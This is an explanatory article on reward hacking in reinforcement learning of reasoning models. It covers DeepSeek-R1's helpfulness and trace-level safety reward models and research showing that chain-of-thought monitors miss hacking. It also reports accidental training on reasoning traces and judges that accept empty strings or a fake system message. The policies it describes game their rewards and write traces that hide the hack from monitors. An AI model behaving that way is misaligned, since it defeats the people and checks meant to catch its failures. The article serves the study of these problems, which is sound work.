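The published evidence for the limit is a short passage and one plot in the supplement to the *Nature* version. The plot shows that over 700 training steps, the reward rises while the share of Codeforces problems that the model solves on a single attempt falls. DeepSeek's researchers call this reward hacking and attribute it to the reward model for helpfulness. They explain that if the reward model has a systematic bias, the policy may learn to write responses that the reward model rates highly but people do not prefer.

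The axis shows the run length, but the supplement does not name the policy or state which prompts it was trained on, how strong the KL penalty was, or whether programmed rewards for reasoning were also in use. It reports one run, with no repeats or error bars. The Codeforces axis runs only from 28% to 36%, so the decline is at most eight percentage points. Without the number of test problems, one can't calculate how much of the decline might be due to chance.

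DeepSeek also published none of the policy's outputs from this run, so nobody outside the company knows what the policy had learned to do. It might have added flattery, headings and lists, or reassuring claims to have checked its work, and each would need a different fix. OpenAI's 2020 project had published some of its over-trained summaries, so readers could see the stock phrases and pleas for help.

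The two curves also measure different things. The reward model was supposed to score helpfulness, while the Codeforces test measures programming. In the 2022 experiments, the gold score measured the same quality as the training score, only more reliably, so a gap between them indicated reward hacking. Here the policy might have become worse at programming while its general answers became more helpful, which would not be reward hacking in the usual sense.

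Another experiment in the same supplement makes this explanation plausible. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's outputs, then trained it with and without the language-consistency reward. The reasoning traces gradually mixed more languages unless the reward was used. With the reward, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly lower. A program computed the reward by counting words, so the lower coding scores can't have come from a reward model's errors. Training towards a second goal can evidently reduce coding ability somewhat even when the score measures that goal fairly well.

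Still, DeepSeek's researchers could read the outputs, and they concluded that the model was hacking the reward. Human ratings of responses from several points in the run would have settled the question. If people had rated the later responses lower while the reward model scored them higher, the plot would show overoptimisation of helpfulness. The distinction mattered less for DeepSeek's decision, since a developer who wants a model that reasons well has cause to stop early in both cases.

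### The gains from the second stage

This single plot contrasts with a large improvement on two tests of general helpfulness, AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard. Both give a model a set of requests and have a judge compare its responses with those of another model. AlpacaEval adjusts the win rate for response length. The scores below come from *DeepSeek-R1* and its supplement. They include LiveCodeBench, which collects recent programming contest problems, because test cases decide its results.

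| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard | LiveCodeBench, medium | LiveCodeBench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 24.7 | 53.6 | 58.8 | 17.1 |
| R1 before the second stage | 62.1 | 75.6 | 81.4 | 33.2 |
| R1 | 87.6 | 92.3 | 83.5 | 34.4 |

The second stage closed about two-thirds of the gap to 100 on both AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. It also moved R1 from behind DeepSeek-V3 to well ahead of it on both tests. V3, which does not reason at length, scored 70.0 on AlpacaEval and 85.5 on ArenaHard.

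How much of this gain came from the reward models is uncertain, because the figures cover all 1,700 steps and DeepSeek gives no scores for step 1,300, when the reward models were introduced. The supplement credits better reasoning with part of R1's advantage over V3 on ArenaHard. R1-Zero provides only weak evidence that programmed rewards alone do little for general helpfulness. It scored far below V3 after 10,400 steps of training on them, but the judge saw only final answers, not reasoning traces, and R1-Zero's final answers gave just the result, with no explanation. The reward models probably account for most of the gain, given its size and the kind of test on which it appeared, but a score from step 1,300 would have been much better evidence.

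A more basic problem with the two tests is that their judge, GPT-4 Turbo, is a language model, so they measure whether a language model prefers R1's answers. DeepSeek had trained R1 with a helpfulness reward model that learned from a language model's comparisons, made with ArenaHard's own instructions. Under these instructions, the judge writes its own answer first, corrects any mistakes in the two responses, and then considers whether each is helpful, relevant and concise. A policy trained on these preferences should do well when another language model applies the same instructions.

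As with the gold model in the 2022 experiments, GPT-4 Turbo's scores can't reveal flaws that it shares with the reward model, so the gains don't rule out reward hacking. If both models overrate answers that open confidently, for example, training could raise R1's ArenaHard score without making its answers any better for readers. AlpacaEval uses different instructions but the same judge, so it might not reveal the problem either, and agreement between the two tests is weaker evidence of improvement than agreement between independent tests would be.

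The gains may still be real. GPT-4 Turbo comes from a different company and will not share all of the reward model's errors. The best-known bias of such judges, a preference for long answers, probably doesn't explain the gains, because AlpacaEval corrects for length and R1's final answers on ArenaHard were fairly short, averaging 689 tokens.

People liked R1's answers too. On the public website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. On January 24, 2025, four days after its release, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model in the ranking that adjusts for style, such as length and formatting. This is good evidence that the finished model was not just exploiting a language model's preferences. It doesn't isolate the effect of the last 400 steps, because users never voted on the version from before the second stage.

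R1's scores on program-graded tests show no sign of the damage seen in the Codeforces plot. Over the second stage, its scores rose by about two points on medium LiveCodeBench problems and one point on hard ones, and it solved all of the easy ones before and after. The programmed rewards for reasoning may have offset any harm from the reward models, or the harm may not have had time to appear. Either explanation would be consistent with DeepSeek's decision to keep the phase with reward models short.

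R1 scored lower than V3 on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers (63.7% against 68.0%). The January version of *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the lower score mainly to harmlessness training, after which the model tended to refuse certain questions, and estimates that R1 would have scored over 70% without it.

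## DeepSeek-R1's two levels of scoring: helpfulness on the answer, harmlessness on the whole trace

The harmlessness training that made R1 refuse some factual questions used a different reward model from the helpfulness training. R1 writes a reasoning trace before its final answer to the user. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, while the safety model scored the trace and the answer together.

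According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek scored helpfulness on the final answer alone so that the score would reflect how useful and relevant the answer was, while interfering as little as possible with the reasoning behind it. It scored harmlessness on the whole output, including the reasoning, to catch any risks, biases or harmful content.

A useful trace often contains false starts, doubts and repeated checks, which a reward model trained on what people like in an answer would probably score poorly. Training would then favour short, tidy, confident traces, and the habit of rechecking, which R1-Zero took thousands of steps to develop, might disappear. Harmful text, however, can do damage wherever a user can read it, and anyone who runs R1's downloadable weights can read the trace. DeepSeek warns that when someone tricks R1 into giving dangerous instructions, its reasoning ability makes those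 instructions more workable. If the trace contains such instructions, the user has them even when the answer declines to help.

### How DeepSeek built the two reward models

For helpfulness, DeepSeek collected questions, excluding reasoning problems, from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data. Each question came with two candidate responses, and DeepSeek asked its chat model V3 which was better. V3 wrote an evaluation and ended with one of five verdicts: either response significantly better, either slightly better, or a tie. DeepSeek repeated this four times for each pair, shuffling the order of the responses each time because LLM judges tend to favour a response for its position. It then averaged the four verdicts and kept the pair only if the difference in score exceeded 1.

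DeepSeek does not say which numbers it assigned to the verdicts. A natural scale would be 2 for "significantly better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for a tie, with negative numbers when the other response wins. On that scale, DeepSeek would keep a pair with verdicts of 2, 2, 1 and 1, which average 1.5, but discard a pair with four verdicts of "slightly better", which average exactly 1. Now suppose V3 always rated whichever response came first significantly better, regardless of content. The verdicts would average 0 if each response came first twice and exactly 1 if one came first three times, so DeepSeek would discard the pair in both cases. It would keep the pair only if the same response came first all four times, which happens by chance one time in eight.

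Averaging reduces errors that vary from one verdict to the next, but not V3's consistent biases. If V3 is biased toward bulleted lists, that bias will affect all four verdicts, and pairs in which only one response has a list will be especially likely to pass the threshold. DeepSeek addressed length bias separately by keeping the preferred and rejected responses comparable in length across the whole dataset, so that the reward model could not simply learn to score longer responses higher.

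DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model in one pass over the remaining 66,000 pairs. The model had the same architecture as R1 except for its output layer, so it was as large as the policy, at 671 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues' 2022 results suggest that a large reward model trained on many comparisons should take longer to exploit than a small one.

Because of the threshold, the reward model learned only from pairs that V3 had scored as clearly different. During reinforcement learning, however, it had to rank 16 answers from the same policy to the same question, many of which probably differed little. GRPO can give these doubtful rankings as much weight as reliable ones.

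To train its safety model, DeepSeek gathered 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, each labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. DeepSeek does not say whether people or a language model applied the labels. Because each response was labelled on its own, the safety model estimates whether a response is safe, not which of two is safer.

DeepSeek trained both reward models on text of up to 8,192 tokens but set no limit on the length of text they could score afterwards. The safety model could therefore be given a trace longer than anything it was trained on. This was probably uncommon, since the general examples in R1's fine-tuning data averaged about 1,400 tokens, including the trace.

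DeepSeek thus used V3 as an LLM judge only when preparing the helpfulness data. During reinforcement learning, the two trained networks returned scores without written evaluations.

### Two prompts, from score to update

DeepSeek assigned each general prompt to either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset, and this determined which reward model scored the outputs. The reinforcement learning data contained 66,000 questions for helpfulness and 12,000 for harmlessness. Because no output received both scores, DeepSeek did not have to decide how much helpfulness to give up for a given gain in safety. It added the programmed rewards for format and language consistency on both kinds of prompt.

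Suppose a user asks how to remove limescale from a kettle, and the policy writes four outputs instead of the usual 16. The helpfulness model receives only the answers, without their traces, and scores them 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. All four outputs use the tags correctly and their traces are entirely in English, so they earn equal bonuses, which cancel when the algorithm subtracts the mean. The helpfulness scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.61, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The algorithm makes every token of the best output, including its trace, more likely and every token of the two worst outputs less likely.

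The language reward still scores the trace here. If a fifth of the words in the second trace had been Chinese, its language reward would have been 0.8 instead of 1, and its advantage would have dropped from 0 to −0.24 even though its answer was the same.

Suppose another user asks how to get into a neighbour's wireless network. This prompt belongs to the safety dataset. Assume the safety model gives scores from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). The table compares DeepSeek's scheme with an alternative in which the safety model receives only the answer.

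| Trace | Answer | Score for trace and answer | Advantage | Score for answer only | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Refuses | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Works out a method | Refuses | 0.30 | −0.72 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Works out a method | Gives the method | 0.10 | −1.24 | 0.10 | −1.73 |
| Harmless | Refuses, suggests asking the neighbour | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.58 |

The second row shows why DeepSeek included the trace. If only the answer were scored, training would reinforce a trace that explains how to break in, because a refusal followed it. Scoring the trace as well discourages such traces, but the penalty applies to the whole output, so it also makes a refusal slightly less likely after one.

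The first and last rows earn the same score, although the last answer is more useful. No helpfulness model scores answers to safety prompts, so the policy loses no reward by flatly refusing them. This may partly explain R1's refusals of ordinary factual questions. The effect can't have been very strong in general, because R1 declined only 5.6% of the questions on DeepSeek's own safety test, compared with 8.1% for V3.

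### How a score on the answer changes the trace

The policy writes the trace first and then an answer that depends on it. The log-probability of the whole output is therefore a sum:

log P(trace and answer | prompt) = log P(trace | prompt) + log P(answer | prompt, trace)

Each update changes the weights in the direction that raises this sum, multiplied by the advantage. The advantage multiplies both the trace term and the answer term, even if the reward depends only on the answer. If the best kettle output has a 900-token trace and a 300-token answer, the helpfulness model never received three-quarters of the text that training reinforces.

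R1-Zero could not have learned to reason without this effect, because its accuracy reward depended only on the final answer. If DeepSeek had dropped the first term, the policy would have learned to write better answers from the traces it already produced, but not to produce better traces. Scoring only the answer therefore still changes the reasoning, but it rewards a trace for the answer that follows rather than for how the trace reads. A remark in the trace that the answer is thorough and carefully checked can't directly raise the helpfulness score.

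One might hope that traces would at least stay informative under such a reward, so that a developer could read them and notice reward hacking. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested this with rewards that were wrong on purpose. ("Chain of thought" is another name for the reasoning trace.) They trained three open models on three tasks, each time with two rewards. One reward matched the stated task and the other contradicted it, and both depended only on the final output:

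- In a length task, the prompt set a word limit and the flawed reward paid for exceeding it.
- In a judging task, the model compared two responses that people had liked equally, and the flawed reward paid for favouring the one by a Gemini model over the one by a Claude model.
- In a coding task, the flawed reward paid for passing some of the tests but not all of them.

By the end of training, the models given the flawed rewards hacked in 87% of outputs on average, compared with 5% for those given the correct rewards. A separate language model, used as a monitor, received the task and the trace without the answer and classified whether the policy was pursuing some other goal. It flagged only 18% of the hacking outputs. In the length task, answers were up to three times the limit, while the traces still contained reasoning about how to stay within it. In some coding runs, the traces shrank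 to phrases such as "Output code". In the judging task, the traces rarely referred to the company whose model had written a response, and a stronger monitor did no better there.

The answers no longer matched the traces. Yan and Hewitt describe this as a loss of monitorability, which is how well someone can detect misbehaviour from the trace. Their figures show more clearly that monitorability was low after training than that it had fallen, because the models did not hack before training and so there was nothing to detect. The tasks also needed little reasoning. A model doesn't have to plan to write too much, so its answer can differ from what it wrote in the trace. Average monitorability stayed about as low when Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, so low monitorability did not require a contradiction between prompt and reward.

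This suggests that reading R1's traces may be a poor way to find out what the policy has learned from a biased helpfulness model. If that model overrates answers with a certain tone, the policy can adopt the tone without mentioning it in its traces.

Yan and Hewitt also tried a remedy that doesn't require knowing the flaw in advance. After a first training run, they showed a language model some outputs with their rewards and asked it to describe what the reward favoured. They kept the description that most increased an untrained model's reward when placed in the prompt. They then trained again from the start, with the description in the prompt for half of the outputs, and updated the model as if the description had not been there. The share of hacking outputs that the monitor caught rose from 18% to 85%. In one coding trace, the model wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution". The hack rate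 fell only from 87% to 79%, so the remedy makes hacking easier to detect but does little to prevent it. It also produced false alarms about correctly trained models, especially in the judging task.

The KL penalty may also influence traces, because it applies to their tokens too. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, told models about loopholes in a coding environment and asked the models not to use them. The models learned to use them anyway. The traces matched the model's behavior in a run without a KL penalty, but not in a run with one. Possibly, the penalty discourages open statements of intent to cheat more than the cheating itself, because such statements are very unlike the reference model's text. This is limited evidence about R1, because it comes from only two runs and R1's penalty was very weak.

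### The dispute over grading traces

The main objection to DeepSeek's harmlessness scoring is that penalising what a model writes in its trace can teach it to omit incriminating reasoning while still acting on it. A developer who grades traces may then get safe-looking traces from a model that is no safer, and lose one way of detecting the problem.

Deliberative alignment, an OpenAI safety method (Guan et al., 2024), teaches a model to reason about OpenAI's written safety rules before it answers. During reinforcement learning, an LLM judge that is given the rules scores the answer without seeing the trace, unlike DeepSeek-R1's harmlessness judge. In the wireless network example, such a judge would accept the output whose trace works out a method but whose answer refuses.

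OpenAI gives two arguments for leaving traces ungraded. First, if nothing in the trace is ever punished, training gives the model no incentive to hide its thinking there. Second, training selects traces that help to reach a high-scoring answer, so the trace should contain reasoning that the model actually uses. Yan and Hewitt's length task is a counterexample to the second argument, at least for behaviour that takes no reasoning. The argument is stronger for behaviour such as a complicated attack on a computer system, which a model would find hard to carry out without working through the steps.

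Much of the disagreement over grading traces arises because traces have two uses. Users may read them as part of the product, which gives a developer good reason to keep bomb-making instructions out. But developers also read traces to check on the model, and for that purpose an honest but unpleasant trace is more useful than a clean one. A developer can avoid the conflict by hiding raw traces from users, or by filtering harmful traces after training instead of penalising them during it. Neither option protects people when anyone can download the model's weights, so DeepSeek had a stronger reason to grade traces than a company that only sells access.

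Even developers who intend to leave traces ungraded have sometimes graded them by mistake. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (its report on the model's tests and safety assessments) saying that it had still not trained on the chain of thought. A few months later, it disclosed that a technical error had exposed traces to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, the same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood suggests that developers test for such mistakes by changing only the trace in a sample of outputs and checking whether the reward changes.

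OpenAI found a similar mistake in its own training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that LLM judges with access to the trace scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs. OpenAI compared these scores with those of judges that could not see the trace and found no easily measured difference. Its measure of monitorability also stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training.

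The review mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion that the damage was probably small, but it describes a kind of damage that these checks would miss. If 0.1% of the affected outputs mentioned a wish for power, and the judges marked down only those, that would be about 15 outputs in every million, too few to show up in an average. Over a very large training run, the policy might still learn not to mention such a wish. Redwood Research estimates a roughly 3% chance that the models learned to suppress something of this kind.

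Redwood also argues that developers should not focus too much on these accidents, because ordinary training on answers may affect traces more. It suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's mainly because they don't separate thinking sharply from answering, so whatever training rewards in answers carries over to their thinking. This is a guess about private training runs, but if it is right, keeping judges away from traces is not enough to keep the traces informative.

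Later system cards suggest that traces are becoming less reliable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling the contents of its thinking, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Neither finding shows that grading traces was the cause, since more capable models may need to write down less of their reasoning or have more control over what they write.

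DeepSeek deliberately had R1's safety model score whole traces, but the model did not score many. The last 400 steps produced roughly 205,000 outputs. If all of them had answered general prompts, drawn in proportion to the sizes of the two datasets, the safety model would have scored about 31,500. The true number was probably lower, because training on reasoning tasks continued during those steps. DeepSeek reports no test of whether R1's traces became less candid, and scoring so few may not have changed them much.

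### Results for R1

The helpfulness model was still unsafe to optimise against for long, even though it scored only the final answer. DeepSeek blamed that model for the hacking in its 700-step Codeforces plot. If that run used the same scheme, the policy found something to exploit in the final answers alone. Withholding the trace stops a policy from using it to raise its helpfulness score, but the policy can still exploit any trait of the answer that the model scores too highly. DeepSeek relied on the 400-step limit to contain that.

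The safety model has the opposite weakness, because text anywhere in the output can change the score it gives. For instance, if it learned to associate phrases such as "I must not help with this" with safe responses, the policy could earn a higher score by scattering them through the trace.

In its safety tests, DeepSeek scored R1 on six public benchmarks, once on the answer alone and once with the trace visible. The trace made almost no difference on five of them. The exception was HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that also covers copyright. DeepSeek reports HarmBench results with and without its own chat service's filter. Higher scores are safer, and the last column gives the average of the other five benchmarks.

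| Model | HarmBench without filter | HarmBench with filter | Other five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.0 | 96.0 | 96.4 |
| R1, answer only | 58.0 | 96.3 | 96.0 |
| R1, trace and answer | 35.0 | 89.3 | 96.1 |

Without the filter, R1 scored 23 points lower when the grader counted the trace as well as the answer. Many of its traces must have contained material that the grader considered unsafe even though the answer was acceptable. DeepSeek had included the trace in its harmlessness scoring to prevent this. The material may not have been very dangerous, because DeepSeek attributes R1's low HarmBench scores to copyright questions, such as requests for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". A model that recalls the lyrics in its trace before declining to print them would lose points. DeepSeek does not break the gap down by type of request.

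On DeepSeek's own test of 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, 25.2% of R1's responses were unsafe without the filter, compared with 17.6% for V3 and 22.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. R1 did about as well as V3 on discrimination but worse on illegal activity (28.9% unsafe against 17.3%) and harm to people (32.5% against 17.5%). A GPT-4o model labelled the responses, and its labels agreed with human assessments in more than 95% of a sample. The comparison with GPT-4o somewhat favours OpenAI, whose results may include its own filters.

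*DeepSeek-R1* rates the model's inherent safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's. It's impossible to tell from these figures whether scoring the trace helped, because DeepSeek published no version of R1 trained with a safety score on the answer alone. Without trace scoring, R1 might have been less safe, and its traces on HarmBench might have been even worse.

In DeepSeek's own service, the filter provides most of the remaining safety. A program checks each user's message against a list of keywords. V3 then reviews the flagged conversations against written safety standards and can have the reply withdrawn. With the filter, R1's unsafe responses fell from 25.2% to 8.5%, while refusals rose from 5.6% to 27.3%. V3 is again an LLM judge, but its verdicts are not used in training. People who run the downloaded weights do not get this filter, and DeepSeek recommends that they build a similar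 one.

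## Judges that accept empty answers: which flaw a model finds first

A language model can judge answers more easily when it has a reference answer to compare them with, and DeepSeek reported that judges used this way were robust against reward hacking. But other researchers have seen judges accept a single punctuation mark as the answer to a mathematics problem, which caused training runs to collapse.

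### Correct answers that a program rejects

Developers use language models as judges despite this risk because matching programs often reject correct answers, as Huang and colleagues found. According to Gupta and Joshi, Xu and colleagues audited 226,000 answers that a program had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. When Xu and colleagues repaired these errors during training, the policy finished with a benchmark score of 54.46 instead of 51.82.

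The gain can be larger outside mathematics. The program that Huang and colleagues used for training accepted only 47% of correct answers on a varied set of science questions. They trained one policy with this program alone and another with a small language model, General-Verifier, rechecking the answers the program rejected. The policy trained with the program alone scored 41.4% on a test of graduate-level science questions, and the one trained with both scored 45.0%.

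### Worthless answers that a judge accepts

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the problem when a training run failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, using the much larger Qwen2.5-72B to compare each response with a reference answer and reply YES or NO. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence rose sharply despite a KL penalty. When the researchers gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions, it answered 94.26% of them with only the words "Thought Process:", and the judge accepted about 90% of its responses.

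They then tested ten such strings on twelve judges, using five sets of questions with reference answers. The strings included a blank space, a colon, "Solution" and "Let's solve this problem step by step." None contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table gives each judge's average false-positive rate and its highest rate for a single string on a single question set.

| Judge | Average | Highest |
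|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B (trained to resist such strings) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The general-purpose judges had instructions to answer NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete. Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the problem because they consist mostly of real attempts at a solution. Qwen2.5-72B correctly judged 94.3% of the answers in one such test, VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges that have reference answers.

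Among the Qwen2.5 models, judges with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more of the worthless strings than those with 7 to 14 billion, which had a low false-positive rate and judged ordinary answers well. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges tend to solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. Removing the question from the prompt cut the 72-billion model's false-positive rate on grade-school mathematics from 87.6% to zero, but on open-ended reasoning problems only from 62.3% to 50.1%. On those open-ended problems, a judge also often needs to see the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

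Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts had inconsistent effects. This cut the rate at which the 72-billion-parameter model accepted empty answers from 51.4% to 5.3% on one general dataset, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 12.8% to 87.6% on grade-school mathematics.

Training the judge to reject such answers worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them all as wrong and added them to a judge's training data. A typical example contains only a statement that "we need to find the mode, median, and average". The resulting judge, Master-RM-7B, rejected nearly all of the ten strings, although none of them was in its training data, and its verdicts on ordinary answers still closely matched people's. Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against it, so they didn't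 test whether a policy could find other strings that it accepts.

### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Huang and colleagues saw a policy find such strings while training against a judge that they had tried to improve. The judge, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, rechecked answers that a matching program had rejected. They fine-tuned it on about 20,000 examples of correct judging. On a fixed test set, this raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%.

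In reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned judge did worse than the original. After about 450 steps, the training score jumped while the gold score from GPT-4o fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with "{" or long runs of random characters. Even its best checkpoint averaged 55.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for the policy trained with the original judge. On the science questions, the two scores diverged after about 200 steps, and the policy ended up slightly worse than before training (35.9% against 36.4%).

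The judge's written reasoning shows how one of these tricks worked. The problem was 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3, and the policy answered only "{". The judge read the bracket as the start of a set, filled in the reference answer to get {0.3}, and accepted the response because it treated {0.3} as equivalent to 0.3.

Another judge, xVerify, gives its verdict without written reasoning. When Huang and colleagues used it in training, the training score stayed within 0.004 of the gold score. In a separate test with 13 kinds of worthless answer, xVerify accepted 0.4% of the answers, compared with 18.8% for the fine-tuned reasoning judge. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a worthless answer more chances to mislead the judge. That can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues' general-purpose judges also gave verdicts without reasoning, and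 many accepted worthless strings. Training a judge specifically to separate correct answers from incorrect ones probably matters more.

A judge's instructions also affect how often it accepts empty answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of Zhao and colleagues' strings but 1.2% of the worthless answers in Huang and colleagues' test. Huang and colleagues' prompt left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense, which probably accounts for much of the difference, though the two tests also used different strings.

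Before fine-tuning, the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model accepted 23.6% of answers that consisted only of symbols, yet the policy trained against it never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues guessed that the policy wasn't strong enough to do so.

### Exposure: how often a flaw earns a reward

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, offer a more precise explanation. Training can reinforce a worthless answer only if the policy happens to write it and the judge accepts it. They call the expected number of such rewards per training step the flaw's exposure. In their runs, the policy wrote 256 outputs per step, so

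exposure = 256 × production rate × false-positive rate

As a judge, Qwen2.5-7B accepted "{" on 69% of the test problems. If a policy gave this answer in 2% of its outputs (an illustrative figure), the exposure would be 256 × 0.02 × 0.69, or about 3.5 rewarded outputs per step. The lowest exposure of any exploited flaw in the main experiments was 1.92, which a policy would reach with this judge by writing "{" in about 1.1% of its outputs.

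Lyu and colleagues tested the idea with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, seven judges and 14 kinds of worthless answer. On its own, the policy produced these answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, which gives an exposure below 0.03 even if a judge accepts them all. The researchers therefore seeded the flaws by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them with each kind of worthless answer. They rotated these shares between runs, so a kind of answer that was common in one run was rare in another, while the judge's false-positive rate for it stayed the same.

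A hidden program checked the policy's answers every ten steps. The researchers counted a flaw as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive checks. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs of 300 steps each. The first flaw exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only six and the highest production rate in two.

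The runs included the two judges from Huang and colleagues' puzzle. On an equal mix of correct and incorrect answers, the fine-tuned judge was right 97.9% of the time and the original 93.3%. But the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. Both judges faced the same three starting policies, so the policy's strength can't explain the difference. xVerify was right 98.5% of the time and no policy exploited it, so high accuracy wasn't itself the cause.

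In the main runs, the seeded answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. In six other runs, Lyu and colleagues seeded only two flaws, and the seeded answers made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one flaw had the higher exposure while the other had the higher production rate or false-positive rate, and they recorded their predictions before training. The table shows three of these runs, one for each pair.

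| Judge | Worthless answer | Production rate | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that an advanced algorithm confirmed the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
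| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system message telling the judge to accept | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

The flaw with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. Exposure also gave a rough idea of when. From the main runs, the researchers fitted the formula

log(step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × log(exposure)

where the logarithms are natural. Doubling the exposure roughly halves the time until exploitation begins. The illustrative exposure of 3.5 gives about step 77. In the six two-flaw runs, exploitation began somewhat sooner than the formula predicted, at 62% to 73% of the expected step.

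Blocking a flaw after a policy finds it may not help for long. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected answers that used the first flaw, and the policy exploited a different flaw only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. A developer who patches a judge therefore has to measure the remaining flaws again.

### Why hard prompts matter

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, all on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None of the 12 runs on easy problems showed exploitation, even though some flaws there had exposures as high as 9.4.

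The advantage calculation explains much of this. Suppose the judge accepts only "{" in a group of eight outputs. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the advantage of "{" is (1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.354, or 2.47. On an easier problem, the judge might accept five correct outputs as well as the "{". The mean is then 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.463, so each accepted output gets an advantage of only 0.54. The same worthless answer therefore gets 4.6 times as much reinforcement in the first group. (Lyu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared differences by 7 instead of 8. The population version would give advantages of 2.65 and 0.58.)

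These groups are examples. Early in the actual runs, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of outputs on hard problems and nearly two-thirds on easy ones, so an accepted output's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

Rejected outputs also affect training, because they receive a negative advantage. Training therefore reinforces an exploit, on average, only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other outputs. A false-positive rate of 60% is far above the average acceptance rate on hard problems but slightly below it on easy ones, where training would discourage the exploit.

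For the same reason, one flaw can displace another. Once most outputs in a group use the first flaw, the group's average acceptance rate approaches that flaw's own rate, and only a flaw that the judge accepts more often can still spread. In both runs with the Qwen2.5-7B judge, "Thought process:" later replaced "{", although the exposure of "Thought process:" before training had been only 1.24 and 1.46. The 1.92 figure therefore describes only which flaws came first in one set of runs, and a flaw below it is not necessarily safe.

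Developers can't easily avoid hard prompts, because a policy learns little from problems it already solves. However, the hard and easy problems in the comparison came from different sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole effect.

### Would this happen without seeding?

Lyu and colleagues planted flaws in one small policy and trained it in short runs. Their results show which of several available flaws a policy exploits first, but are weak evidence of how often an ordinary policy would start writing such answers. In the three control runs where they planted nothing, the policy exploited no flaws.

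Unseeded policies have found flaws in other experiments, as in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly to empty outputs. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the judge to reject the strings the policy had found. This prevented the collapses, but a new search found strings that the fine-tuned judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

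Some newer judges still accept worthless answers. Of two models released in 2026 that Lyu and colleagues tested, Qwen3.6-35B accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted any given worthless string on at most 1.5%. A developer therefore has to test the specific judge with the prompt that training will use.

### Errors that a policy cannot learn to cause

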